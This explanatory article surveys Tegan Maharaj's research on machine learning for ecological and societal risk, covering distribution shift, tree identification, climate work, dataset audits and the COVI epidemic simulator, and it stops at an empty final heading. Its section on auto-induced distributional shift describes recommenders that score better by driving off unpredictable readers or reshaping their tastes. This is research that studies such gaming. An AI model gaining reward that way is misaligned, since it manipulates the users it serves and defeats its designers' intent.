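# Tegan Maharaj's research on machine learning for ecological and societal risk

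## Maharaj's case for treating risk as a machine learning problem

Tegan Maharaj is an assistant professor of machine learning at HEC Montréal, a business school, and a core member of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. Their faculty profile, HEC Montréal's *Tegan Maharaj*, lists a bachelor's degree in biology and computer science and a master's in computer science, both from Bishop's University. Maharaj then did doctoral research at Mila and received a PhD in computer engineering from Polytechnique Montréal in 2022. By January of that year they held a post at the University of Toronto, according to a seminar notice, CARE-AI's *Towards Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2022). The notice also lists them as a co-founder of Climate Change AI, which promotes machine learning work on climate problems. After four years in Toronto they returned to Montréal, where they run the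 ERRATA lab. A 2025 speaker biography, MUTEK's *Tegan Maharaj*, gives the lab's full name as "Ecological Risk & Responsible AI; Theory and Practice" and adds the gloss "learning from mistakes".

Maharaj studies both how machine learning may help people estimate and reduce dangers such as epidemics, pollution and climate change, and how machine learning systems can themselves cause harm when they fail. Maharaj's doctoral thesis contains the fullest explanation of how these two subjects belong together, which depends on a few ideas about how such systems learn.

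### Learning from examples

In machine learning, a computer works out a procedure from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Maharaj (2022), in *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning*, uses the example of naming a bird from a photograph. It is easy to supply photographs paired with species names, but very hard to write rules that lead from the pixels to the name. In training, a program called a model takes an input x, such as the photograph, and produces a prediction ŷ. A loss function L compares ŷ with the right answer y and returns a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in small steps that lower the loss. Deep learning does this with neural networks of many layers, in which later layers combine the patterns that earlier layers detect, such as edges into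 shapes and shapes into wings and beaks.

A model is useful only if it generalizes, meaning that it performs well on data outside its training set. Researchers estimate generalization by setting aside some of the data as a test set and measuring the trained model's loss on it. This estimate relies on the i.i.d. assumption that all examples come independently from one unchanging distribution. Maharaj adds a second assumption, less often stated, that the dataset reflects the population its users care about, and calls it the representativeness assumption. If either assumption fails, the test set shares the training set's faults because both come from the same collection, so a good test score does not reveal them.

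Distributional shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In tasks like the bird example, it takes two forms. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and answer stays the same, as when a model trained on summer photographs is given photographs of birds against snow. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when taxonomists split one species into two and the same photograph now needs a different name.

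A model can also go wrong because its designers asked for the wrong thing. Specification is the task, data and performance measure that designers use to tell a system what they want. In Maharaj's example of text prediction on a phone, designers train the system to guess the word someone is most likely to type, but people want to communicate faster and with fewer errors. In the thesis, Maharaj calls this mismatch a "specification gap". A wide gap weakens alignment, which is the match between what a system does and what its designers and users intend.

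### Two meanings of "risk"

In machine learning, risk is a technical term for expected loss. The true risk of a model f is its loss averaged over the whole distribution p from which the data come:

R_true = ∫∫ p(x, y) L(f(x), y) dx dy

Nobody has the whole distribution, so practitioners calculate the empirical risk, the average loss over the n examples they do have:

R = (1/n) Σ L(ŷi, yi)

The standard method, empirical risk minimization, is to choose the model with the smallest R, on the assumption that R is close to R_true. In ordinary speech, risk is the chance and size of harm. Maharaj uses the word in the technical sense in formulas and in the ordinary sense in remarks on the risks and benefits of AI systems, and the two can differ greatly.

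Suppose a town wants a model that forecasts floods a day ahead. It has records for 1,000 days, and the river flooded on 5 of them. The loss is 1 for a wrong forecast and 0 for a right one, but a missed flood costs the town $2 million and a false alarm costs $5,000. Model A never forecasts a flood, while Model B gives a warning on the 25 days with the heaviest rain. The town later drains a wetland upstream, so in the next 1,000 days the 25 heaviest rainfalls all cause floods, as do 20 moderate ones.

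| Invented case | Missed floods | False alarms | R | Cost to the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before drainage | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | $10 million |
| Model B, before drainage | 0 | 20 | 0.020 | $100,000 |
| Model B, after drainage | 20 | 0 | 0.020 | $40 million |

Model A's average loss is four times better than Model B's, but Model A costs the town a hundred times as much. Putting the dollar costs into the loss function would make training favour Model B. This changes the specification, and it works if people know the costs and agree on them. It doesn't help once the wetland is drained, because Model B then makes exactly as many errors as before, but every error is a missed flood. A cost-weighted loss calculated from the old records would put the damage at $100 a day, when the real figure would be $40,000. Someone can foresee that only by predicting how the model will behave under new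 conditions or by testing it in them.

### The argument of the 2022 thesis

Maharaj begins by objecting that companies and public bodies used AI systems before anyone understood them well. Where the users were least cautious, the results included discrimination in hiring and in predicting reoffending. Maharaj argues that a "do first, ask questions later" approach is not good enough for high-risk settings.

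Maharaj names four areas where deep learning has done well: images, text, speech and other audio, and games. (The list dates from 2022 and would be longer now.) Data in these areas have a layered structure, with small patterns that compose larger ones. Large, well-formatted datasets are easy to collect, often from consumers' use of the internet, and people use the models in conditions that resemble those of training. Maharaj thinks environmental impact assessment, large-scale planning, epidemiology and risk analysis for climate change have the same kind of structure, which is the reason for trying deep learning on them at all. These fields mostly lack the other advantages, because clean data are harder to come by and differences between training and use have serious consequences. The argument depends heavily on the claim about structure, which Maharaj states in the concluding chapter without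 measuring it, so support for it has to come from applied work on each problem.

Maharaj concludes from this that responsible use requires researchers to predict how well systems generalize, including to data unlike the training data. They also need to specify tasks better, or bring the performance measures closer to what people want, and to test systems before release in case the first two efforts fail.

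On prediction, the thesis draws on *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), by Devansh Arpit and colleagues, including Maharaj. Earlier experiments had shown that large networks can fit pure noise, which raised the suspicion that they work as giant lookup tables. As a working definition, Arpit's group took memorization to be whatever a network does to fit noise, and they compared it with learning on real data. On images of handwritten digits, a two-layer network was already close to its best with 4,096 units per layer, while noisy versions of the same data required more units. The networks learned simple patterns first and memorized afterwards. When the group trained networks 100 times, some real examples were reliably classified correctly after a single pass through the data, whereas noise examples were all about equally hard.

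This gives some reason to expect sensible predictions of risk on new data that share the old patterns. It also means that nobody can tell from a model's design alone how well it will generalize, because the data shape what it learns. Maharaj notes that the experiments on these networks covered only images and that a wider range of noise would have been more informative. Later mathematical work produced useful upper limits on a network's error by taking the data into account. Maharaj welcomes this work but notes that the limits describe average performance, and sometimes the extreme cases matter most, as in the flood example.

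The evidence on specification comes from a more distant field, video captioning. Researchers commonly scored computer-written captions by the words they shared with a reference caption, which was a poor measure of quality. Maharaj led work on an alternative called MovieFIB, in which a model fills in a word missing from a description of a film clip. The dataset has more than 300,000 examples, and the scores agreed well with human judgements. This shows that a better measure was possible for captions, but people can check those answers by watching the clip, and no one can check a forecast of ecological damage that way. Maharaj generally advises tying a real-world task to a prediction for which training data exist or can be generated, without optimizing so hard that the model scores well but does the task badly. They say that finding such a prediction is slow work and needs experts in both AI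 and the science concerned.

As a last safeguard before release, Maharaj proposes testing systems with unit tests and sandboxes. Unit tests are small artificial tasks for checking whether a trained system has a particular behaviour, and sandboxes are realistic simulations in which developers try a system out. The sandbox in the thesis is an agent-based model of Covid-19. An agent-based model gives each individual rules of behaviour and lets population patterns emerge from their interactions. A researcher can change one rule and run the simulation again, which is impossible with recorded data. Maharaj points out that probability, the language of most machine learning theory, cannot by itself separate what people observe from what would happen if they intervened. For example, records might show more flood deaths in towns with warning sirens because flood-prone towns buy sirens, but removing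 the sirens would be a mistake. Researchers can test an intervention directly in a simulation, though the reliability of the result depends on the rules its builders wrote.

Maharaj accepts that scores tend to improve with more data and computing power, but argues that larger models do not make this work unnecessary, because bias, distributional shift and the specification gap also grow with scale.

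### Research themes and aims

On their Mila profile page, *Tegan Maharaj*, Maharaj names two research themes that match the two sides of the argument. One is the use of deep models for policy analysis and risk mitigation, where the model is a tool for estimating risk in the ordinary sense. The other is the design of data or test environments for studying how systems learn or simulating their release, where the model is a possible source of that risk. Maharaj also says they are interested in "what goes into" deep models, by which they mean the data, the task and loss function, and the society around the system, with its incentives, norms and biases.

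The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, also profiles Maharaj. Its profile, *Tegan Maharaj*, sets out three aims for the next one to five years. The first is to study generalization in more realistic settings through theory and experiment, including analysis of how long a system runs before it fails. The second is to develop practical methods for alignment and distributional shift, such as unit tests that outside auditors could use. The third is to define new problems for the field and provide first results for others to improve on. Maharaj's examples are pricing negative externalities and estimating the effects of climate change, pollution, epidemic disease or online polarization on individuals.

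The third and most distinctive aim is to quantify negative externalities, which are costs that an activity places on people who have no part in it, as when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours. For a tax or fine to reflect such a cost, someone must estimate the damage in money. A citywide average is of limited use because the smoke reaches only some streets. Maharaj suggests that a technique from the Covid-19 work, in which each person's phone estimates that person's own risk without giving up private data, could help to quantify these costs for pollution and climate change. This would be a considerable extension, because infection depends mostly on who was near whom, which phones can register, while harm from smoke depends on the dose and on years of exposure.

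### The objection that the problems are political

A sceptic may argue that none of these dangers is fundamentally a machine learning problem. A hiring system that discriminates does so because an employer's past decisions were discriminatory and the employer chose to automate them. Pollution goes unpriced because polluters resist paying, and a better estimate of the damage will not change their minds. On this view, technical research addresses symptoms rather than causes, and may even help institutions present political choices as engineering.

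Maharaj grants much of this. The preamble to the thesis describes AI systems as "fundamentally socio-technical" and calls a solely technical approach to responsible development "doomed to failure". People build these systems and use them on other people, and much of what people know about the world does not fit into sets of examples. Maharaj works within the dominant methods anyway, because they believe that concrete progress requires engaging with them.

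On this view, the technical work should give people outside the development team something to act on. Maharaj writes that unit tests could serve as an auditing tool and a basis for regulation, and that sandboxes could show which methods are dangerous in which applications. Technical findings can also bear on who is responsible. Maharaj observes that the successful error limits had to take account of model and data together, which makes it harder for developers to blame a harmful result on biased data rather than the algorithm, as they often do.

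This answer to the sceptic is reasonable and modest. Maharaj presents the uses in regulation as possibilities, and admits that unit tests require expertise to design and do not exist for many undesirable behaviours. An audit also requires an institution with the power to demand it. In the flood example, a simulation with altered drainage could have exposed the missed warnings in advance, but the council would still have had to decide whether to drain the wetland and whose losses to count in the $2 million.

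Since the thesis, the social side has taken up more of Maharaj's teaching and public work. In winter 2026 they taught a doctoral course at HEC Montréal. Its catalogue entry, *Responsible AI*, lists unit-testing, sandboxing and risk analysis alongside participatory design, stakeholder consultation, digital labour, power and justice. It calls for "socioenvironmental responsibility" at every stage, from conception to monitoring. The entry is unsigned, so the wording may not be Maharaj's. A talk in August 2025 at MUTEK, a Montréal digital arts festival, kept the older pairing of responsible AI development with applications. The organisers' notice, MUTEK's *Responsible AI for Ecological Issues* (2025), listed those applications as climate change, public health and the environmental impact of AI itself.

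The clearest shift appears in MUTEK's speaker biography for the same event, which describes Maharaj as increasingly interested in "fundamentally different ways" of creating and understanding AI, including the participatory use of traditional ecological knowledge in modelling. Maharaj belongs to Abundant Intelligences, a research programme that runs from 2023 to 2029 and explores how to integrate Indigenous knowledge and AI systems. In the preamble to their thesis, Maharaj had already complained that machine learning under-represents "other ways of knowing about the world", but there the point described a limit of the research. If the people who hold such knowledge help to build a model, they also gain a say in its specification, including which harms it counts.

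## Work on ecosystems, biodiversity and climate

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Maharaj was using agent-based models to produce training data about ecosystems. Maharaj writes in the thesis that the aim was to learn representations of real ecosystems. A representation is the set of numbers a neural network condenses its input into. A good one keeps the information needed for later tasks, such as telling a recovering forest from a declining one. In the thesis, Maharaj dates the project to "early 2021", almost certainly by mistake, because the Covid-19 papers that followed it date from 2020. Maharaj already had several active projects on modelling ecosystems with deep networks in October 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Not Cool Ep 17* (2019).

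Maharaj does not appear to have published results from this work. Mila's list of their publications, which runs to 2026, includes no paper about it. But other groups have since tried parts of the idea, and it addresses a difficulty in ecology.

### Training on simulated ecosystems

IVADO, a Montréal research consortium that counts Maharaj among its environmental researchers, explains why ecological data are hard to learn from. Labels are scarce because they require experts and field visits. More of the data come from the Global North, and there are few examples of rare species. Climate change also shifts the distribution of the data while people are still collecting them. More data from the same places would ease the shortage of labels but would not make the data representative.

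Ecologists have long used simulations to fill such gaps. *AI Tool for Exploring How Economic Activities Impact Local Ecosystems* (2023) contrasts agent-based models with population-based models, which represent each type of organism by a total. The textbook population-based model of hares (H) and the lynx that eat them (L) has two equations:

dH/dt = aH − bHL

dL/dt = cHL − mL

In the predator-prey equations, hares reproduce at rate a, and lynx kill the hares they meet at a rate set by b. Lynx reproduce at a rate that depends on c and on how many hares they eat, and they die at rate m. The equations do not include the animals' locations, so they cannot show what happens when a road cuts the forest in two. An agent-based model can show this because it gives every animal a position.

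Agent-based models can also supply training data. For example, a reserve might have 40 automatic cameras but only three full counts of its hares, far too few to train a network. A researcher could instead simulate 10,000 reserves, with virtual hares that feed, breed and flee, and virtual cameras that photograph the ones passing by. Because the researcher knows exactly how many hares each simulated reserve contains, the network can learn to estimate the number from photographs. The researcher could then run the network on the real photographs and check its estimates against the three real counts. The Covid-19 project also obtained its labels from simulation, since nobody could measure the viral load of a whole city.

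This approach can give wrong estimates because the simulated animals may not behave like real ones. If the simulated cameras take one photograph for every ten hares, the network will estimate 300 hares from 30 photographs. If real hares are shyer and the cameras take only one photograph for every twenty, there are 600, and more simulated data will not reveal the error. The researcher can make the hares shyer in some simulated reserves than in others, much as the Covid-19 project varied its simulator's settings. The network then learns that 30 photographs can mean a wide range of totals. That range is more accurate than a single estimate but less useful to the rangers, who still need real counts to narrow it.

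*Using AI enhanced agent-based models to support management of wild populations* notes that such models are also often difficult to set up, calibrate and interpret at the scale on which wildlife managers work. A 2025 preprint, *Predicting Ecosystem Resilience Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaces hand-written rules with reinforcement learning, in which a simulated animal tries out actions and learns which ones bring a reward. The paper tests this approach on ten alpine ecosystems with wolves, chamois and vegetation. The approach saves a good deal of manual work, but someone still has to choose the reward, and a poor choice can lead to unrealistic behaviour, since a simulated chamois rewarded only for eating would have no incentive to look after its young.

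Using agent-based models to produce data for machine learning is still fairly new in other fields. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) applies the method to hospitals, using simulated records to test whether a model that predicts patients' outcomes would still work during a mass casualty incident. The paper notes that robustness research has not yet made full use of such simulations. Maharaj was therefore early to try the idea, but whether it works for ecosystems remains unsettled.

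### Identifying tropical trees

Maharaj's current work on biodiversity includes two projects. IVADO lists the first as a collaboration with Étienne Laliberté of the Université de Montréal to identify tropical trees in drone photographs with the help of herbarium specimens, which are dried plants pressed onto sheets. In the second, Maharaj, Olivier Bahn and Andrew Gonzalez study the effects of extreme events on biodiversity. Neither project seems to have led to a paper yet, but related studies show the difficulties the tree project faces.

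According to IVADO (2026), two people need 30 minutes to an hour to survey a 20-by-20-metre plot in a Quebec forest. In the tropics, identifying the species on a single hectare can take months. *Seeing the forest and the trees* explains that the leaves, flowers and fruit that distinguish species are often hard to see from the forest floor, and uses drones to take close-up photographs of the canopy automatically. Someone must still identify the trees in the photographs. Herbaria hold large numbers of plants that botanists have already identified.

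The difficulty is covariate shift, because a dried brown leaf on paper looks little like a green one on a tree. *Overview of PlantCLEF 2021* (2025) describes a dataset for a competition on this problem, with 321,270 herbarium sheets but only 6,316 photographs of plants in the field. About half of the species (495) have no field photograph in the training set. For 354 plants, the organisers supplied both a sheet and a photograph of the same individual, from which a model can learn how the two kinds of image correspond. Drone pictures add a further shift, because most field photographs are taken from the ground.

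Saha, Ouaknine and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Gaps Across Scales in Tropical Tree Species Classification*, measured how much the drone's viewpoint matters. Maharaj is not an author, but Laliberté is. The team used images of Barro Colorado Island in Panama, with labels for 1,999 trees of 84 species, and kept 326 of those trees for the test. They compared close-ups from a single date with views of the whole crown from above, taken on up to 16 dates. The table gives results for Pl@ntNet, a plant recognition model trained mainly on close-up photographs, and DINOv3, a general image model.

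| Images | Pl@ntNet accuracy | Pl@ntNet macro F1 | DINOv3 accuracy | DINOv3 macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From above, one date at a time | 67.8% | 0.37 | 63.6% | 0.31 |
| From above, predictions averaged over dates | 74.3% | 0.40 | 72.3% | 0.39 |
| Close-up, one date | 77.9% | 0.46 | 76.8% | 0.39 |

The F1 score for a species is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's identifications of that species that are right, and R is the share of the species' trees that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average of these scores across species, so a species with three examples counts as much as one with three hundred. In close-ups, Pl@ntNet names more than three quarters of the trees correctly, but its macro F1 is only 0.46 because it does badly on many rare species. As in the flood example, a good average hides failures where they may matter most, since conservationists often care most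 about rare species.

Close-ups beat averaged views from above by 3.6 percentage points, or about 12 trees in a test set of 326, so chance could account for some of the difference. The gap is wider for rare species, which is a better reason to believe that close-ups contain useful detail. Saha and colleagues divided the trees between training and testing at random because a geographical split would have left too few rare trees to test on. That is a sensible compromise, but it means that both sets come from the same island. The scores therefore don't show how well the models would do in another forest, which is the kind of generalization that concerns Maharaj.

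### The climate survey and extreme weather

In 2019 Maharaj contributed to a much broader survey, *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, which ran to nearly 100 pages and was written by David Rolnick and 21 co-authors. It grew out of a lunch at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, after which Maharaj, Rolnick and Priya Donti brainstormed ideas for a workshop and a paper. The survey later appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*. According to its abstract, it identifies high-impact problems, from smart grids to disaster management, where machine learning, in collaboration with other fields, could fill a gap. The survey set out a research agenda, and most of its proposals still needed testing.

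According to the Future of Life Institute episode, Maharaj wrote the part called "Tools for Society", on collective decisions and climate policy. Natasha Jaques wrote its counterpart, "Tools for Individuals". The episode covers multi-objective optimization, a search for options that do well on several goals without first reducing them to one number. A council deciding whether to drain a wetland could use this method to see how much flood protection it would lose for each hectare of new farmland. It could also rule out any plan that is worse than another plan on every goal.

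Another topic is hedonic pricing, which economists use to value things that nobody sells separately. If two similar houses differ only in flood risk and one sells for $20,000 less, the difference is an estimate of what buyers would pay to avoid the risk. The method is directly relevant to Maharaj's aim of pricing negative externalities, but it works only when buyers know about the danger, and house prices don't reflect losses such as the disappearance of a rare beetle.

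Maharaj argues in the episode that climate-friendly options often cost more at first but that almost all make economic sense in the long run. Even if that is right for society as a whole, the people who pay may not be the ones who benefit.

Many of these subjects have since become established areas of research. McGill News' *AI for good* reports that Rolnick's group now works on biodiversity monitoring, crop maps, weather and climate models, and materials discovery. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enhancing nature's contributions to people* describes neural networks trained on vegetation plots across Australia to predict plant diversity at high resolution from climate, geography and human impact. In *Adaptive Learning in Spatial Agent-Based Models for Climate Risk Assessment*, Mohajerani (2025) combined climate hazard data with simulated economic agents that adapt their behaviour.

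Mila lists two works on extreme weather that Maharaj wrote with Mayur Mudigonda, Karthik Kashinath and many others: *Deep Learning for Detecting Extreme Weather Patterns* and *Deep Learning recognizes weather and climate patterns*. Climate models produce decades of global data on wind, pressure and moisture, far more than people can look through. Scientists must find the cyclones in this data to learn whether a warmer world would have more of them. They can set thresholds for variables such as wind speed and air pressure, but different thresholds give different counts. A neural network can instead learn to identify storms from labelled maps.

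This task has the layered structure that Maharaj considers suited to deep learning, and the simulations provide plenty of maps. Labeling those maps is harder. If researchers label them using the old thresholds, the network may just learn to reproduce those thresholds. Expert labels avoid this, but experts can disagree about where a storm begins and ends.

### Auditing the datasets

Ecologists who use machine learning depend on datasets made by other people, so they need to know how they were made. Mila lists two audits that Eshta Bhardwaj led in 2024, with Maharaj among the co-authors. Both draw on data curation, the practice of selecting, describing and preserving data, which grew out of the work of librarians and archivists. The team turned curation principles into a rubric for assessing a dataset's documentation.

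*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* applied the rubric to 25 datasets and found that machine learning researchers struggle to apply standard curation principles. The rubric itself was also difficult to use because machine learning and data curation use some of the same words with different meanings, assessors could interpret the criteria in several ways, and it was unclear how much documentation a dataset's creators should be responsible for. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* then covered 60 datasets that the conference published in its datasets and benchmarks track from 2021 to 2023. It found a need for better documentation of environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management, and recommended changes to peer review.

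The audits assess what dataset creators wrote down, so a well-documented dataset can still be badly biased, but the documentation lets users look for the bias. The organisers of PlantCLEF, for instance, state that about 12% of their herbarium sheets came from a collection in French Guiana and the rest through an American portal, so a botanist in Borneo can tell that the data do not represent the local forest.

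Maharaj also worked with Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and others on *Metadata Archaeology*, which presents a way to find faults directly in the data. The team made small sets of examples with a known property, such as a wrong label, and recorded how a network learned each set. They then sorted other examples by which set they resembled during training. The method could help separate mislabelled photographs of trees from correct photographs of rare species, since a network may be slow to learn both. Discarding every difficult example would remove the rare species along with the mistakes.

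### Traditional ecological knowledge

The 2025 speaker biography that lists Maharaj under Mila includes "anticolonial AI" among the ecological problems they work on, and mentions their membership of Abundant Intelligences, the programme on Indigenous knowledge and AI. It describes no particular model, and Maharaj does not appear to have published one built with traditional ecological knowledge.

Agent-based models seem a natural place to start. A trapper may know that hares move into willow thickets when the snow crusts over, and a modeller can write this as a rule even without recorded examples. But the modeller may keep the rule and lose its context, such as when it fails or who has the right to share it. If the trapper takes part throughout the modelling, they can object to this.

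Communities can use finished AI tools for their own purposes even if their knowledge did not shape the models. For example, the Stockholm Resilience Centre reports that Indigenous groups in the Brazilian Amazon have used drones and AI-based monitoring to protect their territory.

### The environmental cost of AI

All of this work faces the objection that AI consumes energy and water and may do more environmental harm than good. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, a review of future uses based on consultation with conservation and AI experts, calls the concern about energy justifiable.

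The size of the problem depends on the model. Saha's team adapted existing models to fewer than 1,400 labelled trees. If a job like that kept one 400-watt graphics processor busy for two days, it would use about 19 kilowatt-hours, roughly the energy in two litres of petrol. A drive to the field site could easily use more. Training the original models took far more energy, though that energy is spread across the many projects that use them. The objection is stronger against routine use of very large models for tasks that a small one could do. Data centres that cool their machines by evaporation also draw on water that their neighbours may need.

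In the Future of Life Institute episode, Jaques proposed that machine learning could also save energy by showing households which appliances waste power and running devices when the grid is cleanest. According to figures given in the episode, homes use 30% of the world's electricity and devices on standby use 8% of that, so eliminating standby power would save about 2.4% of the world's electricity. Software could achieve only part of this saving, and only if people acted on the information. The saving also would not excuse wasteful uses of AI elsewhere.

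Maharaj has responded by treating the environmental impact of AI as something to assess, and they included it in their 2025 talk at MUTEK. Assessing an individual project means comparing the energy and water it uses with the benefit of any decision it improves. The NeurIPS audit suggests that records of energy and water use are often inadequate for this comparison.

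## Testing systems before release: unit tests and a simulated epidemic

The town's flood model failed because the council drained a wetland, a change the model did not cause. Other systems alter their own data. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) for distributional shift that an algorithm causes by its presence or actions. ADS breaks the i.i.d. assumption because the system's actions affect the examples it receives later.

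Their main example is a recommender that chooses which articles to show people. Its designers score it on how well it predicts readers' clicks. A news site might have 100 readers, half of them sports fans whose clicks the recommender predicts correctly 90% of the time. The other half have mixed tastes, and it predicts their clicks correctly only 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If 40 of the mixed readers get bored and leave, accuracy rises to 83%, although the recommender predicts nobody's clicks better than before. If the site instead shows the mixed readers so much sport that their clicks become 80% predictable, accuracy rises to 85%. Losing readers is covariate shift, and changing their tastes is concept shift. The designers wanted better predictions, but accuracy gained through either shift counts just as much towards the score.

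ADS can also be desirable. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data, because drivers who hear it brake and don't crash. Krueger and colleagues cite a harmful example from earlier research, in which hospital records showed that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk, but only because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital gave these patients less care because they were predicted to be at lower risk, that prediction would become false.

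Designers cannot list every unwanted way to score well, and human ratings do not fully solve the problem, because a system may raise its ratings by changing what people like. This applies to chatbots trained on user approval as much as to news sites. Krueger's team therefore looked at the training method. A system may never learn to use a shortcut that exists, for example if training counts only the immediate result of each action. The team calls such an incentive hidden. The danger is that an engineer switches to a better training method, leaves the goal unchanged, and unknowingly causes the system to start using the shortcut.

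Maharaj writes in the thesis that they took part in the early discussions, framed the work as unit-testing and coined the term ADS with their co-authors. They also proposed the recommender experiments, helped to code and run them, and wrote most of the text about them. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues wrote a workshop version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, with Shane Legg as an additional author.

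### A test for one behaviour

The unit test is a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which a program plays against its past self. At each step it either defects or cooperates, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the program 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, whatever it did last time. But defecting also moves the program to the top row for the next step, where every reward is lower by 1. Over ten steps that start in the bottom row, a program that always defects earns 1/2 once and −1/2 nine times, a total of −4, while a program that always cooperates earns 0.

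Despite its name, cooperating is the unwanted behaviour in this test. It means giving up something now to make conditions easier later, as a recommender does when it drives away readers it cannot predict. The researchers set up training to count only the present reward, so a program should learn to defect. If it often cooperates, the training method is favouring later gains anyway.

In a companion test, the program must predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other stops varying at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but removes all of the other number's variance later.

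Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The team then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the size of the learning steps. With this addition, programs often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain a program that happens to cooperate, and short intervals give the method more chances to copy it.

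Some failures occurred even when the method compared programs after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose five programs are all cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the method copies it over a second program. At the next step the copy also earns 1/2, because the program it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. The method then overwrites the original defector with the copy. One step later both defectors earn −1/2, the other three programs still earn 0, and the method starts copying cooperators again. The method does not use future rewards, but it favours programs in good conditions, which are mostly those that have been cooperating.

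The same correlation misled Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. A program that mostly repeats its previous action will mostly receive 0 when it cooperates and −1/2 when it defects, so it may assign cooperation a higher value. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result, and without those conditions Q-learning always learned to defect.

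### The toy news site

The other experiment can show whether the tests predict anything about recommenders. The team simulated a site with ten types of reader and ten article topics. Each time the site shows a reader an article, that type of reader becomes more interested in the topic. Readers also return more often if the site shows them topics they like. The team trained a small neural network to pick the articles, in 20 runs with population-based training and 20 matching runs without it.

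Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but readers' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. Typically only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that, population-based training caused less shift, perhaps because a weak recommender cannot exploit a shortcut.

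Krueger's team also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates programs among separate copies of the environment. If a program gives up reward to improve its conditions, the next program in that copy gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, although programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of ten with selection at every step. Context swapping failed on the news site, where it slowed learning under ordinary training and did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training. The copies of the site drift apart, so a recommender that moves to another copy serves readers with different tastes.

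The researchers built the shift into the site by making every article increase its readers' interest in the topic, and they call the model "extremely crude". The results therefore can't be used to estimate how much real recommenders change people, but they do support the narrower claim that changing the training method can increase the shift while the goal stays the same. Context swapping made programs pass the unit test but left the problem in place on a slightly more complicated site. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, though failing it is a good reason to investigate. In the thesis, Maharaj says that a larger or real-world experiment would better show how useful the tests are.

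### A simulated Montréal

Early in the pandemic, Yoshua Bengio asked his laboratory for volunteers for a Covid-19 project, and Maharaj, who was already simulating ecosystems, joined. The project produced COVI, a phone app that Maharaj and Bengio (2021) describe as the work of an interdisciplinary team under Bengio. COVI was meant to improve on binary contact tracing, in which an app tells users to quarantine if they were recently near someone who tested positive.

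Binary tracing is often late because people with Covid-19 can infect others before they have symptoms, and most get tested only after symptoms appear. Tests also miss cases. Four days after infection, the false negative rate is 67%, according to the figures used in *COVI-AgentSim* (Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues, 2020). Binary tracing also gives the same order to someone who sat beside a coughing colleague all day and someone who stood near a stranger for 15 minutes.

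The team tried out alternatives in COVI-AgentSim, the sandbox from Maharaj's thesis. Maharaj suggested using an agent-based model, co-led its development and a large group of volunteer programmers, and wrote most of the code for existing illnesses and symptoms. Each simulated person has an age, a home, a medical history and usually a job or school, with statistics from Montréal. When an infectious person spends at least 15 minutes within two metres of a susceptible one, the chance of infection is

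P = 1 − e^(−λ)

where λ grows with the amount of virus the infectious person carries during the meeting, the other person's susceptibility at their age, and the type of place. Symptoms matter too, since people without any pass on less virus. At λ = 0.1 the chance is about 10%, and however large λ becomes, P stays below 1.

The team compared the simulation's results with published data. Simulated hospital admissions and deaths followed Quebec's first wave reasonably well, and symptoms appeared after 5.5 days on average, compared with 5.8 in the literature. Other figures were further off. Simulated people took 19 days to recover instead of 14, and 56% of transmission happened before symptoms, compared with a published 44%. The higher share of transmission before symptoms probably makes any method that warns people before a test look more effective than it is. But the ranking of the tracing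 methods stayed the same when the team varied several uncertain quantities, such as the share of people who never have symptoms.

### How one phone estimates risk

Proactive contact tracing, the method the team developed for COVI, replaces the yes-or-no alert with a running estimate of infectiousness. Suppose Ana wakes on Friday with a fever and enters it in the app. Her phone already holds her age and any medical conditions she chose to report, her earlier symptoms and test results, and anonymous messages about her encounters in the past 14 days. A predictor on the phone uses all this to estimate how infectious she was on each of those days.

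The fever raises the estimates for Wednesday and Thursday as well as Friday. Ana's phone then sends an update to the phones of people she met on those days. Each message carries one of 16 risk levels, which takes only four bits and so reveals little about her. On Wednesday she had lunch with Ben. His phone uses the new message to recalculate his own estimates for the 14 days and may warn the people he has met since. Ben can therefore get a warning before Ana has taken a test and before he has symptoms.

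The app also turns each person's current risk into advice, which ranges from modest precautions to full quarantine. It might advise Ben to work from home for a few days. If he turns out to be healthy, this will have disrupted his life less than two weeks of isolation would have.

Privacy makes the prediction harder. Ben's phone can't identify who sent a message, so ten encounters with one sick flatmate could look like encounters with ten sick people. The app reduces this error by grouping messages that arrive at similar times with similar risk levels. The order of encounters within a day is also unavailable, so the team used neural networks that take an unordered set as input.

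### Training on epidemics that the app will change

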